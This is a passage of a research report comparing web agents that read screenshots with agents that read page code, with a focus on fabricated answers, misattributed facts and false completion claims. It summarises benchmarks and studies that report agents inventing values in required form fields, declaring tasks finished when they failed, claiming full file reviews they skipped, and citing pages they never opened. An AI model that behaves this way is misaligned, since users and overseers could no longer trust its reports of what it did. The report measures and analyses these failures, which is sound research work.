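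| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. In prose, it almost always wrote that it had no replies, yet it invented a reaction in all 40 trials when the form required one. Haiku has a zero in the last column, but it refused to fill in the form at all and wrote an explanation instead. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. A program that needs a completed form would treat those replies as errors.

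Offering an opt-out solved the problem for GPT-5.5 and nearly solved it for Opus, but most of the other models did not use it. Usman also ran five open-weight models with software that allowed only valid forms as output. The opt-out was a valid choice, but the models never used it for the fields describing people's reactions.

Telling models not to infer sentiment was also an unreliable way to prevent fabrication. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models in that part of the study, including GPT-5.5, although each model had only ten trials.

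A second test used support tickets for phone calls without transcripts. GPT-5.5 picked a customer mood from a fixed list in all 20 trials, but in the text field for a customer quotation, it wrote that none was available. The fixed list didn't allow such an answer. Usman counts the moods as fabricated. That is debatable, since the tickets listed details such as high priority and three earlier contacts, which are at least weak evidence of a frustrated customer. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

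PhantomFill tests models on short documents, where they cannot scroll or open another page as a web agent could. Still, a web agent that has finished searching and must complete a form is in much the same position, whether it read the page as a screenshot or as code. If the form required the coffee grinder's warranty length in months, that would encourage the agent to make up a number, and making the field optional might prevent this.

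### Giving credit for "I could not find it"

To test whether screenshots or page code make agents more willing to abstain, researchers need web tasks that have no answer. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for web agents, includes such tasks and counts only "N/A" as a correct reply to them. This scoring shows which agents abstain, but a wrong reply may be either an invented answer or an unfinished search.

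The closest results broken down by input type come from desktop software. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several Windows programs, includes tasks that no agent can complete. GPT-5.2, working from set-of-marks screenshots, handled only 25% of these correctly, and the researchers infer that models often report success falsely. However, some of the other 75% may be runs that continued until they reached a limit, rather than false reports.

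WindowsWorld also shows why impossible tasks alone are not an adequate test. An agent from the automation company UiPath did poorly on ordinary tasks but scored well on impossible ones because it often judged tasks incomplete. An agent that always answers "not found" would get a perfect score on tasks with no answer. Each impossible task therefore needs an answerable counterpart, such as the same product page with the warranty terms restored.

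*AssistantBench* (Yoran and colleagues, 2024), a set of time-consuming web research tasks, measures answer rate and precision separately. Answer rate is the share of questions an agent attempts, and precision is the accuracy of those attempts. Abstaining lowers an agent's answer rate but not its precision. Low precision can result from invented answers or misread pages, and telling them apart requires a record of what the agent saw.

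### Reports of work that never happened

Agents also make unsupported statements about what they have done. A study by the company Decodo compared what vendors promise with what their products do, but did not measure whether agents claimed to finish tasks they hadn't. The headline of TechRadar's September 2026 article on the study, *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, could suggest otherwise because it ended "despite claiming they can".

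*AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Decodo first scored 45 products on how clearly their vendors documented ten functions, such as form filling and purchases. It then tested selected claims and logged crashes, timeouts and unfinished tasks. The scores therefore rest partly on documentation. Neither article reports how often agents falsely claimed success, so the study is not evidence about fabrication.

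Better evidence comes from a study of coding agents, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026). Tosato asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final reports with logs of which files they had opened. The agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. The same method would work for web agents, since software can log which pages an agent opened and which parts of them it received.

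Ordinary users encounter this problem too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, counted 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misreported its own actions, and only 52 (0.8%) in which it misrepresented information that it cited. These are shares of complaints, not of all tasks. Users may also find it easier to notice an unchanged file than a made-up warranty period, and so report the first kind of error more often.

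*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that false claims of success made up 75.8% of AppWorld failures among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished. AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. AI judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work, so a study that relies on such a judge could miss fabricated answers.

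### False completion with page text and with screenshots

One study of false completion includes both kinds of web agent. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on copies of seven websites, first under normal conditions and then with a fault, such as a slow server or a misleading message. A program checked the website's database after each run, so an agent's own account of its work did not affect its score.

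Three models ran both as page-code agents and as screenshot agents. The last two columns combine the study's counts of failure types and are approximate:

| Model | Declared finished but failed, share of runs declared finished: page text | Same: screenshots | Declared finished but failed, share of all runs: page text | Same: screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 66% | 54% | 24% |
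| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 94% | 64% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 65% | 36% | 29% |

Whether screenshot or page-code agents do worse depends on whether false declarations are counted as a share of runs declared finished or of all runs, and the two fabrication rates can reverse the ranking in the same way. When a screenshot agent declared a task finished, it was more likely to be wrong than a page-code agent with the same model. But the screenshot agents declared only 38% to 51% of their runs finished, so a smaller share of all their runs ended in a false declaration. Two of the three screenshot agents failed mostly by repeating an action that had no effect, which leaves the task unfinished but doesn't mislead the user about it.

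Something other than the input may explain these differences. The two kinds of agent ran on different software, and the screenshot agents were already much weaker on the normal websites, where GPT-5.4 completed about 61% of tasks with page text and 10% with screenshots. An agent that completes so few tasks will usually be wrong when it stops, however carefully it reports.

An agent can also declare a run finished while admitting that it failed. To identify misleading endings, Yin and colleagues searched the agent's last reasoning for words such as "saved" or "done". They found such words in 1,454 of the 1,887 runs that the agent ended with a required change missing. A search like this would also count a sentence such as "the form could not be saved".

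Some of the false declarations were based on evidence. In one type of fault, the server returned a success message without changing anything, and the six page-code agents in the study failed 70% of these runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, submitted a product return on a copy of Amazon, received the false confirmation and stopped at the fifth step. It did not invent the confirmation, but it didn't open the order's status page, where it could have seen that the return had not gone through.

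## How agents attach facts to the wrong item or source

A real fact attached to the wrong item, such as another grinder's price, can be harder to spot than an invented one, because anyone who searches the page will find it there.

### Wrong rows, wrong pages and wrong citations

An agent can take a value from the wrong row or field, such as the list price instead of the sale price. A screenshot shows which price lines up with which product if both are in view. Page code makes the connection explicit if the site's developers built a proper table or labelled each price. But styling rules can place elements anywhere on the screen, so the text may appear in a different order in the code than on the screen. Vardanyan warns that accessibility trees sometimes present a page in an order that is hard for a model to interpret, and gives this as a reason to combine them with screenshots.

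An agent that visits several pages can also attach a fact from one page to an item on another. If it keeps only its notes from earlier pages, a note such as "$189, in stock" does not identify the product. A screenshot often shows the product's name or photo, but not once the agent has scrolled past them. The full page code keeps the title and headings, but it may also include facts about related products.

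A wrong identification can affect every later step. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research questions that depend on long chains of facts, describes a question that starts with a picture of an iPhone 15 Pro Max. The agent has to get from the phone's titanium frame to an aircraft and then to a museum. Mistaking the phone for a Samsung device led to the wrong processor, aircraft and museum. An agent that makes this kind of mistake may report facts that are true of the objects it found but irrelevant to the question.

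An agent can cite a page that does not contain the claim. Screenshots usually don't show where links lead, so a screenshot agent may have to rely on its software to supply addresses. HTML contains link targets that an agent can copy, which is especially useful when the answer is an address, as in the shopping benchmark WebMall. But an agent can also copy the address of a page it never opened.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report that cited a page on Volkswagen's website as the "primary source" for six ratings of the company. The agent's log contained 25 failed attempts to open two similar addresses, but no attempt to open the cited one. The ratings may have come from search results or from the model's memory.

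Chatbots that search the web often cite the wrong page for a claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the response, not by the citation next to them. Another 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page in the search results. Moving the citation would fix the first kind of error, but the unsupported claims may be fabrications.

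### How two agents swap the same prices

In a hypothetical example, a user asks two agents to compare two coffee grinders, the Alder and the Birch. The shop's comparison page shows the Birch on the left at $189 and the Alder on the right at $149. The names are at the top of the page and the prices are two screens further down.

When the screenshot agent scrolls down to the prices, the product names scroll out of view. Its latest screenshot shows $189 on the left and $149 on the right. The agent's notes list the grinders in the order the user mentioned them, with the Alder first, so the agent assigns the left-hand price to the Alder.

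The page-code agent has the names and prices in one capture. But the shop's software lists the cheaper price first in the code, and a styling rule moves it to the right-hand column. The agent reads:

```
heading "Birch"
heading "Alder"
...
text "$149"
text "$189"
```

It then matches the first name with the first price. Both agents make the same mistake for different reasons:

| | Order of names | Order of prices | Reported answer |
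|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot agent | Alder, Birch (from the request) | $189, $149 (from the screen) | Alder $189, Birch $149 |
| Page-code agent | Birch, Alder (from the code) | $149, $189 (from the code) | Alder $189, Birch $149 |

The screenshot agent could avoid the error by zooming out until the names and prices appear together. The page-code agent needs each element's position on the screen, or a label such as "Alder price". A program that only checks whether both prices appear on the page would accept either answer.

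### What Mind2Web 2 measured

OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2 Overview* introduces a 2025 benchmark that checks both answers and their sources. The Ohio State University group wrote 130 tasks that require long searches on live websites. One task is to find the change that first added support for a certain AI model to a public software library, the people who contributed to that change and where their profiles are. In a trial on 30 tasks, people took an average of 18 minutes per task.

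For each task, the group prepared a judging program that splits the requirements into a tree of yes-or-no checks. The program extracts the answer's claims and the URLs it cites for them. An AI model then receives the text and a screenshot of each cited page and decides whether the page supports the claim. The group reviewed 720 checks and found seven errors by the judge. Four occurred because the evidence was in a collapsed section that the software had not captured, a problem that web agents face too.

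The benchmark's hallucination rate comes from human annotators rather than this judge. They examined answers from five systems on 30 tasks and counted an answer as hallucinated if it had at least one of two faults:

- **An invalid source**, meaning an address that had expired, was malformed or did not exist.
- **An unsupported answer**, meaning that the cited page was irrelevant or that the answer misstated what it said.

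The rate was 23% for OpenAI Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. It was at least 50% for each of the other four systems: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro Search, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, and OpenAI's browser agent at the time, Operator. With one answer per task, 23% is seven answers out of 30, and the margin of error runs from about 12% to 41%.

This measure combines errors with different causes. A made-up address is a fabrication, a distorted price is a misreading, and a citation to an irrelevant page is a misattribution. It also leaves out claims with no source, so an agent could lower its error rate by citing less.

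The rates cannot show whether screenshots or page code work better, because the group did not test any system with each input separately, and the systems also differed in their models, search tools and training. ChatGPT Search answered in under a minute after a few searches, while OpenAI Deep Research took more than eight minutes and had been trained for long research tasks. Open Deep Research used a general-purpose model and often failed because it used its tools incorrectly.

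Operator often reached the right page but reported a slightly different web address, in one case wrong by only a few words. It worked from screenshots, so it may have been reconstructing addresses that it could not copy. The group suggests instead that the model struggled to keep track of details in a long history. A test that added the current address to each screenshot could help distinguish these explanations.

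Newer results do not include updates to these rates. The OSU NLP Group's leaderboard reports task completion, time and answer length, but no hallucination rate. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) introduces another benchmark, DeepHalluBench, which tests for hallucinations throughout the research process and includes questions that have no answer.

On Mr.LHDR, GPT-5.5 answered 43.1% of questions correctly, but only 34.3% of its responses also stated every required intermediate conclusion correctly. Guo and colleagues did not check whether those conclusions came from pages the agent had read. When they tested one model with and without images, images raised its score for correctly linked conclusions from 21.6% to 34.2%. This suggests that images help agents follow a chain of evidence, but Guo and colleagues did not compare screenshots with page code in this test.

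### Answers that go beyond the evidence

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, tests agents for unsupported answers on 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. For each task, people listed the facts an agent would have to see to justify an answer. An AI judge then looked for those facts in the agent's screenshots and checked whether they supported the agent's claims. The judge agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample of 126 runs.

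In one run, an agent had to find out what the health website WebMD says about burnout. It gave the plausible answer that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. But the only page it had reached was a list of search results on topics such as "Diabetes Burnout", and the statement did not appear there.

An agent based on Gemini 3 Flash appeared to succeed on 83.2% of tasks, but only 48.6% of its runs ended in a fully supported answer. In 21.8% of runs, it saw the required evidence but added claims that went beyond it. In the other 12.7%, it never saw all the evidence it needed. Three people reviewed 27 runs that the judge placed in this group and confirmed 25.

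Nam and colleagues also told the Gemini agent not to use its internal knowledge, and in a further test added examples of how to collect evidence. Combining their English and Korean results gives these shares of all tasks:

| Instruction | Appeared successful | Fully supported | Appeared successful but not fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 48.6% | 34.5% |
| No internal knowledge | 63.2% | 43.6% | 19.5% |
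| No internal knowledge, with examples | 54.5% | 37.3% | 17.3% |

They conclude that prompts alone are not enough, because the share of fully supported answers fell. But the share of answers that looked successful without full support fell much more. The basic instruction removed 33 such answers but also 11 fully supported ones, a trade many users would accept. Some of the 33 may have become failures that still contained unsupported claims, so the benefit could be smaller.

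Every agent in this study received both a screenshot and text at each step, so the results do not show which input is better. But the judge accepted only evidence from screenshots, so it may have marked some facts as unsupported when the agent had read them in the text.

### Citing a region or an element

Developers could require agents to identify the part of a page that supports each claim. An agent can draw a box on a screenshot, quote the text or name an element in the page code.

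*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) compared two ways for models to cite evidence. Six open-weight models were given 719 questions about PDF documents from *CiteVQA* (2026), a benchmark that scores an answer together with the region cited for it. In one version, the models gave the coordinates of a box around their evidence. In the other, they quoted the evidence word for word, and separate software found the matching part of the page.

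When models cited evidence by coordinates, 82% to 97% of their correct answers came with the wrong evidence. When they quoted the evidence instead, the share fell to 39% to 65%, while answer quality barely changed. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from the difficulty of giving positions, which also causes screenshot agents to miss buttons they can see. Training one small model to quote better evidence lowered its rate of wrong evidence to 28.4%.

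Models can also learn to locate evidence more accurately. In *Chain of Evidence*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models five page screenshots, mostly irrelevant ones, and asked them to answer a question and mark the evidence. On Wikipedia pages, GPT-5 answered 81.2% of questions correctly but located the evidence correctly only 31.7% of the time. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task answered 82.3% correctly and located the evidence correctly 80.4% of the time. Reducing the screenshots to 512 by 512 pixels cut the smaller model's accuracy to 72.2% for answers and 64.4% for locating evidence.

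A model can cite the right pages and still give the wrong answer. When questions required inferring something the pages did not state directly, the trained model chose the right pages 99.5% of the time but answered only 30.5% of the questions correctly. Neither experiment measured whether requiring models to cite evidence reduced unsupported claims. Both supplied the documents or pages in advance, so the models did not have to browse for evidence.

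Software can check page elements more easily than boxes. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026), a benchmark for extracting information from live websites, prompts for each value and the path to its element in the page tree. A program can then follow the path and compare the text there with the value. This only works if the path is correct, but Kim and colleagues found that models often gave invalid paths when they had to derive them from HTML.

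Other systems reject claims that lack evidence. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim includes a pointer to its source, and software retrieves that source before accepting the claim. The software compares exact values itself and sends interpretations to a separate model that receives only the claim and the cited content. *WebGym* (2026), a training environment for screenshot agents, marks an answer as failed if any of its claims do not appear in the agent's screenshots. Such rules could discourage fabrication, but measuring their effect would require comparing the same agent trained or run with and without them.

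To catch the swapped grinder prices, a check has to verify both the price and the product it belongs to. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark in which the user's goal changes during the task, has its judge check whether a single accessibility-tree capture shows that the subject has the claimed property. This would rule out answers that combine a product name from one page with a price from another. But a judge reading the grinder page's tree could match the first name with the first price, as the agent did, and approve the wrong answer.

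## Comparisons that change only what the agent sees

Giving one model the same tasks several times and changing only what it sees is a more direct test than Mind2Web 2's comparison of different systems. Several teams have run tests close to this, but nearly all of them measured success. The closest most of them come to counting fabrications is a precision score or a list of failure types. One study labels hallucinated answers with and without vision, but the way it does so makes the result hard to interpret.

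### The same shopping tasks with a tree, a screenshot or both

In *WebMall*, Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) built four online electronics shops from 4,421 real product offers and wrote 91 tasks that send an agent from shop to shop. One task is to find every offer of a certain AMD processor, and another is to find the cheapest white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage. The current version (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, with up to 50 steps per task.

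In a search task, the agent submits the addresses of product pages. If *A* is the set of addresses it submits and *G* is the correct set, then

- precision = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*A*|
- recall = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

and the agent completes the task only if *A* = *G*. Suppose three shops sell the processor, and the agent submits two of those pages and the page of a similar processor. Its precision and recall are both 67%, but it has not completed the task.

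Each cell below gives completion first and precision second:

| Model and task group | Tree | Tree + screenshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4**: specific products | 69.3% / 90.4% | 52.3% / 84.7% | 64.4% / 77.3% |
| Cheapest product | 54.4% / 68.9% | 43.3% / 54.2% | 36.7% / 36.7% |
| Vague requests | 64.4% / 87.6% | 50.6% / 84.1% | 35.8% / 57.3% |
| Cart and checkout | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 79.5% / 93.8% |
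| Search and purchase | 62.5% / 75.0% | 75.0% / 87.5% | 25.0% / 37.5% |
| **Qwen 3.6 Plus**: specific products | 51.5% / 80.4% | 39.4% / 73.1% | 0% / 8.3% |
| Cheapest product | 54.4% / 65.6% | 16.7% / 16.7% | 3.3% / 5.0% |
| Vague requests | 38.3% / 56.8% | 28.6% / 35.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Cart and checkout | 78.6% / 92.9% | 67.0% / 81.3% | 0% / 28.6% |
| Search and purchase | 75.0% / 75.0% | 12.5% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |

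In all three search groups, both models had lower precision and completed fewer tasks when they received screenshots as well as the tree. For GPT-5.4 on specific products, precision fell from 90.4% to 84.7% and completion from 69.3% to 52.3%. GPT-5.4 did better with both inputs only on the tasks that combine a search with a purchase.

However, the groups are small. The figures for specific products are consistent with a group of 23 tasks, of which GPT-5.4 completed 16 with the tree, 12 with both inputs and 15 with the screenshot alone. Chance could explain much of a difference that size. The drop in precision may also have little to do with images. When Peeters and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the tree and a notepad for recording products, its precision on specific products fell to 82.6%, lower than with the screenshot. Any extra material in the prompt might have had a similar effect.

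On tasks involving specific products, GPT-5.4 completed more tasks with the screenshot alone than with both inputs, but with lower precision. The recall figures help explain this. With the screenshot alone, recall was 68.5%, only slightly above the completion rate of 64.4%, so most answers were either exactly right or contained almost none of the correct set. With both inputs, recall was about the same but completion was much lower, because the agent more often submitted part of the correct set.

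### Why a wrong address need not be invented

WebMall's precision score comes closer to measuring false answers than plain success does, but an agent can still submit a wrong address after seeing a real page. It may have opened the page of a similar processor and misread the model number. It may have found the right Xbox in two shops but missed a lower price in a third. If the request was vague, such as for keyboards suited to remote work, it may have read everything correctly but judged a product differently from the people who wrote the task.

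A web address is fabricated if nothing the agent observed contained it, for example if the agent put it together from a shop's name and a product's name. Researchers could compare every submitted address with the agent's log to test whether screenshot agents, which usually can't see link targets, fabricate addresses more often. But the published scores don't separate fabricated addresses from other wrong ones.

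A missing answer also seems to count as zero precision. Given only screenshots, Qwen used 49 of its 50 steps on average, and Peeters and colleagues found that it kept clicking the same invisible or outdated element until it ran out of steps or the software stopped it. Its precision on vague requests was 0%, but this doesn't show that it invented addresses, because it may not have submitted any. Some of the gap between GPT-5.4's 90.4% and 77.3% may also come from runs that ended without an answer.

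Qwen's failure also shows that the screenshot setting changed more than what the agent saw. Qwen had to identify the elements it clicked by number, and Peeters and colleagues conclude that it lost track of which number belonged to which element when the page was redrawn. A screenshot agent that clicks by position would not have had that problem.

### Single controls on clean and cluttered pages

In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) let some of their agents click by position. They wrote 2,910 short tasks, each about one control, such as a date picker or a slider. In one task, a page shows three similar small tables labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table for late payments in euros and press that table's Apply button. People needed fewer than three steps per task on average, while agents were allowed up to 20. A program, not an AI judge,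 checks the final state of the page.

Every task runs in four settings:

- **Tree.** The agent receives a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and names elements by ID.
- **Set-of-marks.** The agent names elements by the numbers on the screenshot.
- **Pixel.** The agent receives a plain screenshot and clicks by coordinates.
- **Browser-Use.** The agent runs on separate software of that name, which supplies screenshots and page code and allows up to four actions per turn.

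These are the success rates:

| Model | Tree + screenshot | Set-of-marks | Plain screenshot | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 78.8% |

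The study never gives the agent text alone, so it can't show how an agent using only page code would do. Adding the tree to a screenshot and letting the agent name elements by ID raised GPT-5 mini's score by 34 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by about 2. Models that already click accurately have less to gain. The benefit of full HTML also depended on the model in the tests by Enomoto and colleagues.

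Whether GPT-5.4 did better with the plain screenshot or the tree depended on how cluttered the page was. On pages without clutter, it completed 86.1% of tasks with the plain screenshot and 81.6% with the tree. On pages with medium clutter, it completed 72.6% with the plain screenshot and 82.3% with the tree. Averaged over the models, medium clutter lowered the completion rate by 14.3 points with the plain screenshot and 0.2 points with the tree.

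Guan and colleagues found that clutter made agents pick the wrong target, such as the Payouts table instead of Invoices, and this is the result most relevant to answers. An agent that confuses two tables when it clicks could also misattribute a price by reading it from the wrong table. This is a guess, because ComponentBench doesn't ask agents to report anything.

Its failure types concern handling controls more than reading. Across 8,864 failed runs in the first three settings, the most common problems were setting a slider to the wrong point (20.2%) and losing an open menu or selection before finishing (19.9%). In 11.2% of the failures the agent chose the wrong target, and in 3.6% it entered the wrong value. In another 11.6% it never pressed the button that confirms a change. An agent that then told its user the change was saved would be making a false claim. The published shares combine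 the three settings, so they don't show which input led to which failure.

### One set of tasks on six designs

The benchmark by Ishmam and Marino does include text-only agents. They ran three small open-weight models on a wiki, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web. All three models can process both text and images, so the same model could work from any of the four inputs:

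| Model | HTML | Tree | Screenshot | Set-of-marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 24.3% | 23.0% | 0.6% | about 12% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 12.6% | 12.8% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.3% | 18.3% | 8.8% | about 11% |

The two rounded figures are averages over the six designs. Every model succeeded more often with text, but the results for plain screenshots are probably a poor measure of vision. Clicking and typing required an element's ID, which was included in the HTML, the tree and the numbered boxes but not in a plain screenshot. Even a model that read the page perfectly would have had to guess the ID.

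Set-of-marks is the fairer comparison with the tree, and the gap is smaller but still large for the Qwen models. Qwen3-VL 8B completed 2.6% to 21.4% of tasks with set-of-marks, depending on the period the design came from, and 19.4% to 27.5% with the tree. The oldest wiki design puts the search box at the bottom of a long page, and several models never found it. These results count against Yutori's argument that appearance varies less than code, at least for small models and for changes over decades.

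The tasks favour text somewhat. Ishmam and Marino judged that an agent can solve 74.5% of the goals from text alone, and that visual information is necessary or helpful for the rest.

Some of the benchmark's tasks, which Ishmam and Marino call hallucination traps, test directly for fabrication. In one, the user asks for the article about India's prime minister testing positive for COVID-19, and the correct reply is that no such article exists. The comparison of the four inputs mixes these traps with the other tasks and reports success only by website and design, so it doesn't show how the input affects fabrication.

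One failure that the study describes shows how an agent can give a wrong answer whatever its input. The agent searched for articles about Morocco from 2009, noted that it had found exactly one, and then told the user "Two". It had read the pages correctly but contradicted its own notes in the last step. Ishmam and Marino say this kind of mismatch is especially common in vision-language models and in models without further training on web tasks.

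In the second, a tree-reading agent had to say which of two plane crashes was deadlier. The question included the headlines of two articles, one mentioning 42 deaths and the other giving no number. The agent opened neither article and chose the crash with 42 deaths because the other headline didn't state a figure. It presented this as a finding, although it had no evidence about the death toll of the other crash. The answer was wrong, and a single search would have found the text it needed.

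### Tasks that need pictures

Benchmarks whose tasks can mostly be solved from text will tend to favour page code. Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *VisualWebArena*, went the other way and wrote 910 tasks that all depend on images, such as buying the cheapest red blanket in a category. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, since Gemini 3 Pro later completed more than half of these tasks, but they show clearly what the images added:

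| Input | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | GPT-4 | 7.25% |
| Tree + captions | GPT-4 | 12.75% |
| Tree + captions + screenshot | GPT-4V | 15.05% |
| Set-of-marks + element list + captions | GPT-4V | 16.37% |

A separate model wrote a caption for each picture on the page. Adding these captions raised success by 5.5 points, and adding the screenshot as well raised it by another 2.3, so about 70% of the combined gain came from information the agent received as text. For facts that appear only in product photos, a page-code agent with good captions may be able to do much of what a hybrid agent does. Captions could also introduce errors. If the captioning model calls a blue blanket red, the agent will have apparent evidence for a false statement.

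None of these settings gives the agent a screenshot without text. The last two use a version of GPT-4 built to accept images, so the model changes slightly too. The benchmark includes 46 impossible tasks, for which the agent has to stop and explain why it can't do what the user asked. Koh and colleagues count these tasks in the overall success rates, so those rates don't show whether images made agents more likely to stop.

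Smaller comparisons also gave mixed results. Agents working on the business applications in *EntWorld* (2026) did best with the tree and a screenshot together, worse with the tree alone and worst with the screenshot alone. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 runs on a calendar site with the tree and 9 of 105 with the tree and a screenshot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

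*DECEPTICON* (2025) shows why task success is not a reliable measure of truthfulness. It tests agents on pages with dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. With the tree alone, the agent completed 41.7% of tasks and fell for the trick in 45.0%. Both rates were higher with a set-of-marks screenshot. The agent probably fell for more tricks because some rely on visual cues that the tree leaves out. If a shop falsely displays "only 2 left" and the agent repeats it, the answer is not fabricated, because the agent has evidence for it, but the user still ends up with a false belief.

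### One study that labels hallucinated answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *See and Remember*, come closest to the comparison that developers need. Their agent, V-GEMS, answers questions by exploring a website from its home page. It normally reads page text with one model, Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Before it commits to that, it gives the page *s* a score,

Φ(*s*) = text quality + relevance + structure + special cases,

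and if the score isn't above a threshold, it brings in a second model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, which can process images. A page scores low if it has very little text, if the text has little to do with the question, or if its code suggests an image gallery or a CAPTCHA. The system therefore uses vision only where page text looks inadequate.

V-GEMS has two other additions, a record of visited addresses that helps it backtrack and a counter for questions such as "how many professors are listed?". Wang and colleagues tested every combination on 680 questions:

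| Other additions | Average score without vision | With vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Counter | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Address record | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Vision raised the score by 0.12 in the basic agent but by only 0.06 in the full one, so some of its benefit overlapped with that of better navigation. The agent also switches to a different model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, to examine the page when the score is low, and that model might have done better even with only the text. The study doesn't include a control in which Qwen3-VL-Plus reads only the text of those pages, which would separate the effect of vision from that of changing models.

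An AI judge sorted the wrong answers into types, including refusals, incomplete answers and hallucinations. Wang and colleagues write that the vision step and the counter together "significantly" reduced hallucinations. They show this in a chart without giving figures, and they don't say how much of the reduction came from vision.

Part of the reduction in hallucinations would have happened because the agent got more answers right with vision. If an average score of 0.50 means that half the answers were wrong, vision cut wrong answers from 50% to 38% of the total. If every type of error had shrunk in proportion, hallucinations would have fallen by 24%. Users would have received fewer hallucinated answers, but the agent would have been just as likely to invent something when it didn't have the right answer.

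The labels also depend on what the judge received, which was probably only text. The judge's instructions define a hallucination as a specific fact that appears nowhere in the supplied "Web Information". The published prompt has only text fields, and the paper doesn't describe giving the judge any images. Elsewhere, the paper defines hallucination by comparison with "retrieved DOM content".

This could favour vision or count against it, depending on where the text came from. If the judge received the page's own text, a date that the vision model misread from a banner would not appear in it, so the judge would label the misreading a hallucination and make vision look worse than it was. If the judge received the agent's notes, anything the vision model invented and wrote down would look like evidence, making vision look better than it was.

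The judge's categories also differ from fabrication and misreading as defined here. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to name the runner-up of a basketball tournament from a table row that lists Australia as the winner and China as second. The paper classes the answer "Japan" as a hallucination because it isn't in that row, and "Australia" as a reasoning error because it is. By this report's definitions, "Australia" is a misattribution. "Japan" is a misreading because it contradicts a table the agent had in front of it, and it would be a fabrication only if the agent had never reached the table.

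The study offers some evidence that adding vision to a page-code agent reduces false answers on pages with poor text. It doesn't show how large the reduction is, and it doesn't compare page code with screenshots, because the agent never works from screenshots alone.

### A screenshot agent and its tree-reading teacher

Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, present a pair of agents that look like a natural experiment. MolmoWeb works from screenshots, plus the page's address and title. It learned mostly from recorded runs of an agent that used Gemini 3 Flash and read only the accessibility tree. Both could take up to 100 steps on tasks from live websites:

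| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash, tree | MolmoWeb-8B, screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 85.6% | 78.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 44.8% | 35.3% |
| DeepShop | 55.3% | 42.3% |
| WebTailBench | 63.5% | 49.5% |

The tree-reading teacher succeeded more often on all four. But as Gupta and colleagues point out, the teacher is presumably a much larger model. It also names elements by ID, whereas MolmoWeb has to click the right position and read text from pixels. Small type and long passages sometimes caused MolmoWeb to fail, which suggests that some of the gap comes from the input.

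The same results table seems to show the opposite for GPT-5, which scored 70.6% on WebVoyager with the tree and 90.6% with set-of-marks, but more than half of that gain could come from extra steps. The tree agent was limited to 30 steps and the set-of-marks agent to 100. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 improved the Gemini tree agent's score by 11.2 points with the same input. The set-of-marks figure for GPT-5 also comes from a different team.

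MolmoWeb's training may have taught it to fabricate answers, which the success rates don't measure. The teacher read the tree, which can include text outside the viewport, while the software saved a screenshot of each step for the student. If the teacher answered from text that the screenshot didn't show, the student learned to state a fact without seeing evidence for it. The same could happen with the 2.2 million questions about screenshots in the training data, because a model wrote the questions and answers from the tree. Gupta and colleagues removed examples that mentioned features of the tree such as element IDs, but that filter would not catch an ordinary price from further down the page. They didn't test whether MolmoWeb reports things it can't see. Developers who train screenshot agents this way could check for this by removing every example whose answer isn't legible in the saved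 screenshots.

### The comparisons side by side

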